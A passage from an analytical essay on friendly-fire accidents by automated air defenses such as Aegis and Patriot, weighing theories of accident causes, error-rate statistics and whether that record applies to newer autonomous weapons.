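For *Vincennes*, he found evidence that the Navy's investigators had not looked for. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. Jaffe recalls "literally screaming" at his boss because he wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. When RCA sent the Navy its software requirements, he says, the Navy reviewed them in one meeting of a few hours. Fogarty's 153-page report on the inquiry refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

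Jaffe's account may be influenced by hindsight, because he is recalling an argument decades later, after a disaster that proved his point. Ding therefore also relies on a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The review came out three weeks after the shootdown, but the auditors had finished their interviews in March 1988, before it happened. They reported that RCA tested Aegis on land, without firing missiles, and on a different version from the one on ships. In the sea trials, crews could guess roughly when a test target would come and from where. Hindsight cannot explain these findings, but they show poor testing in general and do not mention the altitude display.

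His theory also fits an accident outside air defense. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker after its crew became confused about which station controlled the steering, and ten sailors died. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts about the ship's touch-screen controls. When it finally surveyed crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical throttles.

Ding also looked for a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its programming unit, which develops tools in short cycles with the people who use them. The software began to fail as the number of flights grew, and the unit worked with the planners to make several repairs within 12 hours.

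He acknowledges the limits of this evidence. All his cases are American, partly because he had access to American archives and interviewees. Each accident had several overlapping causes, so it is hard to say how much any one of them mattered. Kessel Run's success involved a single mission, with lower stakes than a missile launch. He adds that it may be unwise to start programming a system like nuclear command without fixed requirements.

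### What people knew beforehand

The theories predict different findings from an investigation. If Perrow is right, investigators should find that the decisive causes were combinations of failures that nobody expected. If the organization failed, they should find poor training, or warnings that nobody acted on. If Ding is right, they should find a predictable fault that users had no real chance to get repaired.

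| Accident | Known to someone and left alone | Apparently not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | No sign on the display of whether an aircraft was climbing | Another ship reusing the airliner's old track number |
| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft classified as anti-radiation missiles; unreliable Mode 4 | A transponder failure that the cockpit did not show |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile tracks | "Ready" releasing a shot; the seeker finding a jet |
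| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Intermittent IFF | IFF, the data network and a radar plane all giving trouble on one night |

The Tornado shootdown is the strongest evidence that these accidents were foreseeable. Ding quotes Scharre's finding that operational tests had shown Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the problem nor covered it in operators' training. The IFF problems were also known, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Ding's explanation is that Raytheon, Patriot's contractor, built each upgrade to meet technical requirements and left the crews to cope with the remaining problems.

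Ding accepts that the F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best, because the false track from overlapping radars would have been hard to discover during development. But false tracks in general were familiar by April 2003, since Patriot soldiers had struggled with them before the invasion. Nobody seems to have foreseen the rest of the sequence that led to the shootdown.

Part of that sequence came from the standby setting, which units had adopted as a safeguard after the loss of the Tornado. This supports Perrow's argument, because every safety measure adds something new that can interact with the rest of the system.

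The reused track number on *Vincennes* is harder to classify. It was an unlikely coincidence that a third ship gave that number to a jet at that moment. But Aegis changed track numbers automatically, and Ding argues that its designers should have made it alert the operator when it did so. They could have guarded against confusion over numbers without predicting this coincidence.

The accidents were combinations of failures, as Perrow would expect, but most included a known fault, and repairing it would often have prevented the accident. An encrypted reply from the Tornado would have kept the computer from labeling it a missile, whatever else went wrong that night. Perrow could answer that another aircraft would have met a different combination later. He would probably be right, which means that accidents will never fall to zero. That does not make the weapon ungovernable, because the four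 tests allow for accidents as long as people can limit them, stop them in time and learn from them.

### How the Navy and the Army ran their systems

Aegis and Patriot have similar capabilities, and contractors developed both by the waterfall method, so Ding's theory cannot easily explain why the Navy and the Army used them so differently. Scharre made the fullest comparison in *Army of None*, after visiting the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia.

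The biggest difference he found was in who sets the firing rules. On an Aegis ship, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting the rules, called doctrine statements, months before a deployment, based on the threats they expect, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew switches the statements on with the weapons disabled by a hardware key, to see whether normal traffic would trigger them. A Patriot crew in 2003 chose from a handful of modes whose rules the designers had written years earlier. A trial like the Navy's might have shown that jets descending toward Kuwait met the criteria for a missile.

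The officers in charge also differed in rank and experience. Only an Aegis ship's captain, or an officer to whom the captain has delegated the power in writing, can activate the doctrine. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training center, had 18 years of experience when he took command of a destroyer. The lieutenant who had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado had just finished training.

Galluch's sailors showed Scharre several simulated engagements. Firing by hand took them less than a minute. In Auto-Special, the fully automatic setting, Aegis fired within seconds, but the crew kept the key in the safe position until a target appeared and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. In another simulation, they destroyed their own missile in flight. *Army of None* contrasts this caution with the Army's habit of "trusting the system without question", as the Army's own investigators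 put it.

The Navy's key works much like the standby setting that failed on Patriot. Both block an automatic launch until someone lifts the block after a target appears. The Navy's advantage was largely that Galluch's crew understood that turning the key would fire the missile, while the director near Karbala apparently thought there was another decision to come.

Training helped prevent such accidents. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews learn from using their system every day at sea, while Patriot crews mostly watch their screens, even on deployment. The Army also judged Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they had ready, so a commander who made the training harder risked a worse score. Kahn and colleagues reach a similar view of the Navy and the Army, and add that several qualified sailors on an Aegis ship help identify each track and can do so manually even when the system is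 in an automatic mode.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Scharre watched a simulation led by the head of the school, which doesn't show how an average crew performs under difficult conditions. Much of the criticism of the Army comes from Hawley, who knew Patriot far better than Aegis.

Kahn and colleagues also warn that the Navy's preference for human judgment has its own risks, and they treat *Vincennes* as a case of people wrongly disregarding the machine. They overstate this by writing that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, when it had only recorded data that pointed that way. But the warning is sound, because the captain's adviser trusted what his colleagues said over the altitude displayed in front of him.

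### Whether *Gettysburg* undoes the comparison

In 2018 Scharre wrote that nothing like *Vincennes* had happened on an Aegis ship for nearly 30 years, and he took this as proof that high reliability was possible. He can no longer make that argument in the same form after *Gettysburg*, which had an experienced captain who made the decision to fire.

The accident is consistent with high-reliability theory if *Gettysburg* was not a high-reliability organization that night. Joint training, fault reporting and teamwork had all fallen short, as the theory would predict before an accident. But the theory explains nothing if the Navy counts as reliable only until a ship makes a mistake. At the least, the accident shows that good habits across a service do not guarantee good habits on a particular ship.

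Scharre's later thesis, *Autonomous weapons and stability*, is more pessimistic than his book. It compares the two older theories across more than 25 cases, including Aegis and Patriot, and concludes that Perrow's better describes fully autonomous weapons in war, partly because armed forces lack everyday practice in realistic conditions and an enemy is trying to make things go wrong. Both problems applied to *Gettysburg*, although people made the decisions there.

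The shootdown weakens the comparison with the Army less. The Navy's rules, keys and written orders are meant to keep the system from firing when the captain does not want it to, and neither *Vincennes* nor *Gettysburg* fired against its captain's wishes. Both captains chose to fire because they had misidentified an aircraft. Testing the doctrine statements with the weapons disabled will not reveal that the IFF is about to stop showing friendly replies. The Navy's practice may well be better than the Army's was at preventing unwanted automatic fire, but not much better at preventing misidentification.

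### What each theory would have armed forces do

If Perrow is right, the safest course is to limit the weapon. Armed forces can keep automatic fire off except during a mass attack, or build in a pause so that one error does not lead straight to the next. Scharre compares the person who approves each shot to the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. The land-based guns that protect American bases from rockets and mortars use both kinds of safeguard. Their computer marks off a no-fire area around friendly aircraft, and a person checks that each target is a rocket or mortar round.

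Such a pause takes time, which a ship facing a fast missile may not have. UNIDIR also doubts that pairing people with machines is enough to prevent accidents. More autonomy can increase operators' workload and leave them struggling to understand what the system is doing when they have only seconds to intervene.

High-reliability theory suggests preventing such accidents by changing the organization, through more joint training, honest reporting of near misses, and junior crew members who will contradict a captain. These changes could have prevented much of what went wrong on *Gettysburg*, and they do not require a new weapon. But they are expensive, and the Navy has to keep paying for them as crews change. Hawley doubted that such changes would ever be made in the Army, which he called "too sloppy an organization" for the rigor these systems need.

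Ding proposes changing procurement so that crews try early versions while the contractor can still alter the design. That would remove some hazards before crews have to be trained to avoid them. The change would be slow to help crews who already have the old equipment, and frequent updates could create a new problem if crews train on one version and fight with another. Ding is also skeptical that the Pentagon will make the change. Contractors profit from the existing method, many procurement officials learned their jobs under it, and a review by the Software Engineering Institute found that the department praised the newer methods much more than it used them.

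The known causes most strongly support improving organizations and procurement, because someone had already noticed so many of the faults. Limits on the weapon are still worth having for faults no one has noticed. They are also the quickest remedy, since a commander can turn off automatic fire the same day, while rewriting software or training a crew takes longer.

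## What long service with few accidents proves

Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx have been in service for about forty years with few publicly known accidents, and people who think these weapons are under control often cite that record. A commander deciding whether to turn off automatic fire would want to know how often it goes wrong. Calculating that rate also requires a count of how many chances the weapons had to go wrong, which is much harder to find.

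### Two shootdowns, five rates

Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows why that count matters. Hawley wrote in the Armed Forces Journal that American units made 11 engagements. Nine hit Iraqi ballistic missiles and two hit friendly jets, so 18 percent were fratricides, or mistaken attacks on one's own side.

The 18 percent is exact for the 2003 engagements but a very rough guide to the next war, because one more accident would have changed it a lot. If every engagement carries the same chance of fratricide, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for that chance runs from about 2 to 52 percent. If the chance were below that range, two or more fratricides in 11 engagements would happen less than one time in 40, and if it were above the range, two or fewer would be just as rare. The 2003 engagements alone can't narrow the interval further.

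Adding the incident in which an F-16 fired on a Patriot battery makes three incidents in 12, or 25 percent, with an interval of about 5 to 57 percent. But the battery launched nothing in that incident, so the figure no longer covers only shots by Patriot.

The two shootdowns seem few compared with the number of friendly flights, which the Defense Science Board put at 41,000. The coalition air command's tally of 30 April 2003, *Operation Iraqi Freedom – By The Numbers*, lists 41,404 sorties in 720 hours. It leaves out special operations flights, Army helicopters and some coalition flights, so the true number was higher. Tankers, transports and other support aircraft flew about half the sorties it counts.

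The board also wrote that Patriot units had "millions" of possible observations of friendly aircraft. It did not show how it reached that figure. Multiplying 41,000 flights by 60 fire units gives about 2.5 million, but this assumes that every unit could detect every flight, which no radar on the ground in Kuwait could do.

| What one counts | Number in 2003 | Rate for two shootdowns |
|---|---|---|
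| Engagements by American Patriot units | 11 | 18 percent |
| Days on duty, for 60 fire units over 30 days | 1,800 | One in 900 |
| Fighter and bomber sorties | 20,733 | One in about 10,400 |
| All sorties in the air command's tally | 41,404 | One in about 20,700 |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | About 2.5 million | Less than one in a million |

These rates are all correct, but they measure different things. A pilot about to take off would care about the rate per sortie, while a crew about to fire would care about the 18 percent, because it is the share of Patriot shots that were aimed at friendly aircraft. That share depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had hit them all while making the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 2 percent, but the pilots would have been in the same danger.

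One in 20,700 is a small risk, but it was large relative to the other threats to the jets. The air command lists seven crewed coalition aircraft lost to enemy fire, six of them helicopters. Iraqi fire therefore destroyed one fixed-wing aircraft, an A-10, while Patriot destroyed two, even though coalition crews reported 1,660 Iraqi launches of surface-to-air missiles and rockets.

Patriot's success rate also depends on which missiles are counted. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported that the system had intercepted all nine missiles it engaged. Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, had already called the claim of a perfect record "a wild twisting of the facts", according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). She pointed out that the Army's own report documented 23 Iraqi launches. The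 air command counted 19. The Army's count is the better measure of how well Patriot hits what it shoots at, since the board found that only nine missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Samson's count is more useful for judging how many of Iraq's missiles Patriot stopped.

### What a clean record can rule out

Most ships and batteries have never fired on friendly forces. Even a perfect record needs statistical analysis, though, because a weapon with a fairly high error rate can still go a long time without an error.

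If the chance of an error is *p* in each engagement, the chance of getting through *n* engagements without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest error rate that an error-free record leaves plausible is the *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. Unless *n* is very small, that rate is close to 3 divided by *n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is close to *e*^−3, or about 5 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 error-free engagements, for example, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

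The destroyer *Carney* faced 51 engagements during its Red Sea deployment, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*, and nobody has publicly reported that it fired on a friendly aircraft. If it never did, 51 engagements are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, only that its rate of such errors was below about 6 percent. Even with an error rate of one in 20, which no navy would accept, the ship would have had a 7 percent chance of completing all 51 without an error.

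It takes an enormous amount of use to show that an error rate is very low. The hypothetical sealed gun described earlier picks a wrong target once in a million engagements. To confirm this from experience, a navy would need about three million engagements without an error, which would take 3,000 years at 1,000 engagements a year.

The rule also makes the weapon look safer than the record justifies, because it treats engagements as independent and alike. But accidents come in clusters. Patriot's two shootdowns happened within 11 days, and *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly jets within about a minute. A hidden fault or confused crew that causes one error makes another more likely. Conditions also vary, so a hundred clean engagements with working IFF give a captain little evidence about how safe an engagement will be when the IFF fails.

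### Why years on watch count for little

Someone defending the record might argue for counting time on watch rather than engagements, because a weapon on watch could also fire when it shouldn't, and it mostly doesn't. By this argument, forty years of not shooting at airliners is some evidence that such weapons are governable.

Long service with few accidents is some evidence that these weapons are governable, but it is much weaker than the years of service suggest. If each of the roughly 900 Phalanx guns that NavWeaps counted served for 30 years, their combined service would be 27,000 years. But crews keep the gun in standby or on hold for most of a ship's life, and an error also requires a harmless object nearby that might look like a threat. If each gun spends one hour a year in automatic mode with such an object in range, those 27,000 years include only 27,000 hours, or about three years,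 when an error could happen. The one hour is a guess, because navies do not seem to publish how long their guns spend in automatic mode. Even if it were ten hours, nearly all the service would still provide no evidence about automatic fire.

Armed forces also keep friendly aircraft away from these weapons where they can. They plan routes around the batteries, and after 2003 the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning jets. A weapon that stays safe because people manage the airspace around it may well be governable. But its clean record then reflects those precautions as well as the weapon itself, so it can't show how safe the weapon would be without them.

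The record's omission of most near misses is a bigger problem. If Riggs's sources are right, Patriot computers in 2003 labeled the Tornado, both F/A-18s or something near them, and 15 other tracks as missiles. That is at least 18 false labels, compared with nine real missiles that the batteries engaged. Crews fired on two of the 18 and held fire on the rest. Counting all the false labels makes the computer look far less reliable than two errors in 11 engagements would suggest, and its human supervisors much more reliable. Almost all of this is public only because a television reporter knew the soldiers.

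Much of the missing information exists. Ziezulewicz (2025) reports in *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* that the Navy now reconstructs an engagement from the ship's data in about 48 hours, down from about 40 days for the first one in the Red Sea. Analysts with that data could probably count how often a ship labeled a friendly aircraft as hostile and then corrected the label. The Navy has published no such count, and the full report on Patriot is classified. Keeping weapons data secret is reasonable in wartime, but a government that does so can't expect outsiders to accept the record as proof.

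### Fifteen months in the Red Sea

The Navy's fight with the Houthis tested its ships far harder than the decades before it. Bryan Clark, a retired Navy commander at the Hudson Institute, told Task & Purpose that the Navy used more air defense missiles in those 15 months than in all the years since the 1991 Gulf War. This is his estimate, not an official count, but it suggests that ships fired these missiles much less often in the earlier decades.

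By January 2025, ships had fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles and a combined 20 of two other types, according to Ziezulewicz. The admiral who released these figures said the ships used about two rounds for each incoming missile. At that rate, the 220 missiles would have been fired at about 110 targets. If Clark is right, there were fewer than that in the three decades before October 2023. Even 110 engagements without an error would be consistent with a true error rate of almost 3 percent.

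Then *Gettysburg* fired on its own side. One such incident in about 110 targets is a little under 1 percent, a rate quite consistent with the record of the quiet years. The accident looked like a break with a long safe history mostly because there had been so little shooting in that time. Scharre was right in 2018 that nothing like *Vincennes* had happened on an Aegis ship for nearly 30 years, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it sounded.

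The Navy also says its forces engaged more than 400 drones and missiles over the same period. Dividing by that number lowers the rate to about 0.25 percent, with an exact interval from less than 0.01 to 1.4 percent. But the 400 include targets that aircraft engaged, which are not evidence about Aegis. One carrier group alone reported 770 "total engagements" in nine months, including "non-kinetic" ones, in which nobody fires anything, according to Janes. The group launched 155 of the Navy's Standard Missiles. Someone could therefore make *Gettysburg* look like a rare exception by choosing the 770, or alarming by choosing the 110. I would put most weight on the 110, but it is only an estimate.

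### The war with Iran

The largest totals come from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* reports that the Army neutralized more than 1,200 missiles and drones in the campaign, and that it had engaged 125 ballistic missiles during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025. US Central Command told Congress that all the partners together had intercepted over 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. Central Command declined to give TWZ separate figures for the Navy and the Air Force.

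Defence Industry Europe's *Operation Epic Fury* gives a much smaller total of more than 1,000 drones and 700 ballistic missiles over 38 days. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, attributed 1,700 interceptions to the United States and its Gulf partners, according to the Washington Free Beacon. The larger total includes attacks on Israel, which probably explains part of the difference.

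| Forces and period | Published total |
|---|---|
| US Navy, Red Sea, October 2023 to January 2025 | Over 400 drones and missiles engaged |
| US Army, 12-day war, 2025 | 125 ballistic missiles |
| US Army, Epic Fury, 2026 | Over 1,200 missiles and drones |
| United States and Gulf partners, Epic Fury, 2026 | 1,700 missiles and drones |
| All partners, Epic Fury, 2026 | Over 7,500 missiles and drones |

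No public report appears to blame an American ground battery for shooting down a friendly aircraft in this war. If the Army made no errors in 1,200 engagements, the rule of three would put its error rate below 0.25 percent. That looks like a large improvement on the 18 percent of 2003, and some of the improvement may be real, since the Army changed Patriot's controls and training.

But most of the difference is because Iran fired far more than Iraq did. The rate per flight is a fairer comparison. American aircraft had made more than 11,000 combat flights by 28 March, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). At the 2003 rate for all sorties, 11,000 flights would produce about 0.5 Patriot shootdowns, and at the rate for fighters and bombers alone, about one. So even if nothing had improved since 2003, the chance of a month like this one, with no Patriot shootdowns, would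 have been somewhere between 35 and 60 percent.

The record of automated air defense also depends on what shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March. CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests batteries on the ground. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. TWZ found this plausible because all six airmen survived and one jet had lost its tail fins, which fits a small missile from behind better than a large one from the ground. Neither government had confirmed the weapon when Air Data News covered the case. The three losses belong in the record only if the Journal's report is wrong.

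### Compared with what?

People certainly choose the wrong target sometimes when they do more of the work themselves. Unless we know how often, we cannot tell from an automated system's error rate, even a good one, whether automation made things better or worse.

Over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots destroyed a pair of Black Hawk helicopters that belonged to their own country's army. None of the 26 people on the helicopters survived. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* recounts that the pilots had flown past to look at the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi Mi-24 gunships. The crew of an American radar plane, which was supposed to be tracking both pairs of aircraft, did not stop the attack. The pilots misidentified the helicopters despite having a direct view of them, which a Patriot crew never has of its target.

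On 17 July 2014, a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The missile crew most likely thought they were shooting at a Ukrainian military aircraft. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor air defense system at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 (PS752), which had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. According to Iran's official account, the crew did not properly realign their launcher after moving it, mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach their commanders, and fired without permission.

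In the most recent case, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after another US aircraft targeted the jet by mistake. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that a US official confirmed American forces had fired on it. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. The Pentagon announced at the same time that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", so anyone counting these accidents in future will have to search for both terms.

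| Case | Who chose the target | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Two fighter pilots, partly by eye | 26 |
| MH17, 2014 | Crew of a Buk launcher | 298 |
| PS752, 2020 | Crew of a Tor launcher | 176 |
| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | Reportedly one fighter pilot | 0 |
| F-16, December 2026 | Crew of another US aircraft | 0 |

Comparing these 500 deaths with the three airmen who died when Patriot computers mistook jets for missiles gives only weak evidence that people are the greater danger. Nearly all of the 500 died on the two airliners, and those cases are poor examples of unaided human judgment. Bode and Watts treat both as failures of air defenses with automated features, alongside *Vincennes* and Patriot. A crew that fires at a symbol on a screen makes a human decision, but bases it on what a machine has shown them. Only the Black Hawk case comes close to people relying on their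 own eyes, and even there the pilots who fired had radar and IFF.

The number of deaths also depends on which aircraft is hit, since an airliner carries hundreds of people and a fighter carries one or two. If the Tornado had been a troop transport, the same error would have made the Patriot death toll many times higher.

Above all, nobody has counted how often fighter pilots and missile crews looked at a friendly aircraft and correctly held their fire. In the two wars with better figures, missile crews had the worse record in one and fighter pilots in the other. In 2003, coalition fighters flew about 20,000 sorties with no known shootdown of a friendly aircraft, while Patriot shot down two. In March 2026, a fighter reportedly shot down three, while American batteries are not known to have shot down any. But Iraqi aircraft stayed on the ground in 2003, so coalition pilots had almost no reason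 to fire at anything in the air, whereas pilots over Kuwait in 2026 were hunting drones in crowded airspace. In both wars, the group with the worse record may have had more opportunities to shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake.

The five cases do show the narrower point that removing automation would not end these accidents. In the Black Hawk shootdown, people chose the target at close range in daylight and still chose wrongly, and anyone who cites the Patriot shootdowns as a reason to prefer human judgment has to account for that error.

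Even with equal error rates, people and machines would pose different risks. The two F-15 pilots made their mistake once, in one place. Patriot's classification rules ran on every battery with the same software, and the Navy found that the IFF fault on *Gettysburg* affected other Aegis ships. A shared fault can stay hidden for years and then appear in several places within days, which an average rate does not show.

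A fair comparison would give the same recorded radar tracks, with friendly, civilian and hostile aircraft mixed, to a computer alone, a crew alone, and a crew with a computer. All three would then have the same number of chances to fail. Armed forces could run this test with data they already have, though it would not reproduce the fear of a real attack.

### The lives and ships that the defenses saved

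A fair account of the record includes the attacks these weapons stopped. The Defense Science Board reported that none of the Iraqi missiles Patriot engaged in 2003 caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces. The U.S. Army said the system had "undoubtedly saved many lives".

Patriot killed three friendly airmen in 2003 and stopped nine missiles. Nobody can know how many people those missiles would have killed, but it would very probably have been more than three, which would mean that Patriot saved more lives than it took. Many ballistic missiles land in empty desert, but one Scud killed 28 soldiers when it hit the barracks at Dhahran in 1991. In 2003 the coalition also feared chemical warheads.

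The benefit is clearer at sea. Clark told Task & Purpose that the Navy came through the Red Sea fighting with "no losses". Two missiles had killed 37 sailors on *Stark* in 1987, so even a few hits could have killed more people than all the close-in gun accidents described earlier. The 400 intercepted drones and missiles don't amount to 400 ships saved, however, because some would have missed and others were heading for merchant ships or for Israel.

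The head of Central Command told Congress that interceptions in the Iran war had saved thousands of lives, according to The Jerusalem Post. He published no calculation, but the claim is believable. With more than 7,500 interceptions, saving 2,000 lives would require an average of about one life saved for every four interceptions. A single drone that gets through can kill several people. Around the time friendly fire brought down the F-15Es, whose six airmen all survived, one of the Iranian drones attacking Kuwait hit a base and killed six Americans, TWZ reports.

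These benefits show that air and missile defenses are worth having. They are weaker evidence for automatic fire, because the alternative to a Patriot in automatic mode is usually a Patriot in semi-automatic mode rather than an undefended base. About four-fifths of the interceptions in the Iran war were of drones. A drone flying at an assumed 50 meters per second takes more than six minutes to cover 20 kilometers, ample time for a crew to check one target and authorize a shot, though a large swarm would quickly use up that time. The case for automatic fire rests mostly on such swarms, sea-skimming missiles, and the roughly 1,500 ballistic missiles. No published figure separates the shots a person authorized from those the computer took alone.

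## Whether the record carries over to newer autonomous weapons

Even if armed forces published how many shots their computers fired without a human decision, the figure would describe only guns and missile batteries firing at missiles, drones and aircraft. The "nothing new" argument also depends on its fourth premise, that newer autonomous weapons are similar to these systems in the ways that matter, so that forty years with Phalanx and Patriot can count as experience with, say, a drone that searches for tanks.

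Newer autonomous weapons vary in how closely they resemble automated air and missile defenses, and two current ones differ a lot. Israel's Harpy is a drone that circles over an area for a couple of hours, detects radar signals, and dives into a radar that matches its stored list. The design dates from the 1990s, but it is still one of the best-known weapons that hunt ground targets by themselves. Bullfrog, from the American company Allen Control Systems, is a machine gun on a motorized mount that shoots down small drones. It finds them in camera images using machine-learning software, which learns patterns from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. The company has said that a person approves the shot.

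### The conditions behind the record

Older air defenses mostly recognize targets by speed and path. This works well for ballistic missiles, because little else in the sky moves like one. But in 2003 a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, and its crew shot the jet down.

Harpy relies on radar signals, which are also distinctive, but they are better evidence of what an object is than of whose it is. Where both sides' radars emit similar signals, a Harpy could attack a friendly radar, as an F-16 pilot did in 2003 when firing on an American Patriot radar.

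Vehicles are even harder to identify as friend or enemy. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which allied troops drive a Soviet-era T-72 tank. A model has learned to associate T-72s with the enemy, so it labels the tank hostile with 89 percent confidence. The model's confidence can be high even when the label is wrong. A sharper camera would not help, because the tank really is a T-72.

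Bullfrog still fires at airborne targets, but small drones fly slowly, and both sides in a war may use the same commercial models.

Crews of the older weapons were usually close to them. A Phalanx crew is aboard the ship that the gun protects, while nobody supervises a Harpy after launch. Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system can do before someone corrects it. That harm depends on the system's task, its surroundings and how long the correction takes. A nearby crew can do little about a two-second Phalanx burst, but it can prevent the next one.

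Time also weakens whatever a commander checked beforehand. Suppose a commander makes sure that no friendly radar truck is in the area a Harpy will search. Ten minutes later, a truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour could have arrived from almost seven kilometers away. After two hours it could have come from 80 kilometers away, and the area it might have started from is 144 times as large. Ireland raised this problem at UN talks that opened on 31 August 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that an operator's assessment of a target "degrades over time" as the weapon keeps operating. (How long the law should let a weapon run unsupervised is a separate question.)

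Defensive use makes a Phalanx's targets easier to identify because they come toward it. An object's very fast approach toward a warship is some evidence that it is a weapon, whereas a parked truck gives no such evidence. A weapon that has to find its targets may also have to search places where people live, while a ship often has only water around it.

But defending something also makes crews quick to fire, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a crew counts only lives, and that firing at a friendly jet kills two people while failing to fire at a real missile kills 37, as on *Stark*. If *p* is the chance that the track is a missile, firing can be expected to kill fewer people than holding fire whenever 2(1 − *p*) is less than 37*p*, or when *p* is above about 5 percent. The crew could therefore reasonably fire at something that is probably not a missile.

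Now suppose a drone is hunting tanks. Letting a tank go for the moment might lead to one death on average, while a mistaken attack might kill 20 people on a bus. The drone should then attack only if the vehicle is more than 95 percent likely to be a tank. These figures are invented, and commanders weigh much more. Still, an attacker can usually let a doubtful target go, so an army could set an offensive weapon far more cautiously than a Patriot.

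The last condition is that people wrote the rules by hand. The RAF's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown could identify Patriot's criteria as too broad, and an Aegis captain can read the doctrine statements before approving them. A learned model has no such list of rules, so engineers can measure how often it is wrong on test images but usually cannot trace a particular error to its source. Retraining to remove one error may also introduce another.

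In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States repeated its view that the type of algorithm does not matter to the law of war, just as it does not matter whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. That seems reasonable as a point about law, which governs how people use a weapon. But it does not help anyone predict a learned system's errors from Patriot's, or repair the system after an accident.

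*Algorithmic Fratricide* draws another contrast between old and new weapons too sharply. It locates the 2003 failure in a single battery's identification system and warns that a learned model's fault would repeat in every copy, but Patriot's broad criteria were also part of shared software. Scharre gives a better reason to worry about copies. Without supervision, many weapons with the same fault could keep attacking friendly forces until they ran out of ammunition, a risk he calls "mass fratricide".

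| Condition behind the record | Harpy | Bullfrog |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes targets by speed and path | No, by radar signals | No, mainly by appearance |
| Crew nearby | No | Usually |
| Defensive use | No | Yes |
| Hand-written rules for recognizing targets | Largely | No |

A drone that used a learned model to hunt vehicles far from its operators would keep none of the four. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflict zones, but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Such weapons have almost no public record of their own, so people may be tempted to judge them by the record of air defense.

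### Reassurance and warning

Armed forces learned to limit the older weapons. Aegis crews test their firing rules with the weapons locked, the Army required Patriot operators to approve each engagement, and ships keep their close-in guns on standby most of the time. A defender of newer weapons can argue that the same institutions will learn to limit those too.

The United States adds that engineers who program how an autonomous weapon will behave in combat can consider how to protect civilians years before anyone uses it, an opportunity that rifle designers do not have. Good limits written during development would then apply every time, even when the operator is tired or frightened.

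The limits in the record suited weapons operated by a crew at a console. Nobody can put a Harpy back on standby when it is circling over enemy territory. Its owner needs other limits, such as a smaller search area or a shorter flight, and Patriot's history provides little evidence about how well those work. Some of Patriot's limits came only after three airmen had died. The practice of setting limits carries over best, and that is a weak argument against new rules.

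Others read the same record as a warning. Air defense crews had radar that could measure a target's speed and height, officers on duty, and sometimes minutes to decide, yet they still shot down an airliner and friendly jets. On this view, a weapon with a harder task and no crew should do worse.

This argument is persuasive about identification, since telling whose vehicle is on a road is at least as hard as telling whose jet is in the sky. It is less persuasive as a forecast of more accidents overall, because the older conditions were unfavorable in some ways. The crews of *Vincennes*, *Gettysburg* and the Patriot batteries all thought something was attacking them or the forces they were protecting. There is less reason for a drone to shoot first when nobody is aboard. Newer sensors may also prevent some of the old errors, since a good camera in clear daylight could distinguish a Tornado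 from a missile.

### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts think both of these readings overlook what armed forces got used to between accidents, which matters more to them than the number of accidents.

They use "norm" to mean an understanding of what is appropriate that guides how a group behaves, even if nobody has written it down. In their account, experts in how people work with machines saw the danger in the operator's shrinking role, and some armed forces adjusted their tactics, but governments did not reconsider whether to keep adding automation. By the time diplomats began discussing human control in 2014, a weak form of it was already normal.

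Diplomats who write a demanding standard for human control may condemn weapons that many of their own governments use. But a standard that every existing weapon meets would count a person who has six seconds to stop a gun as being in control, and the makers of newer weapons could ask for the same treatment.

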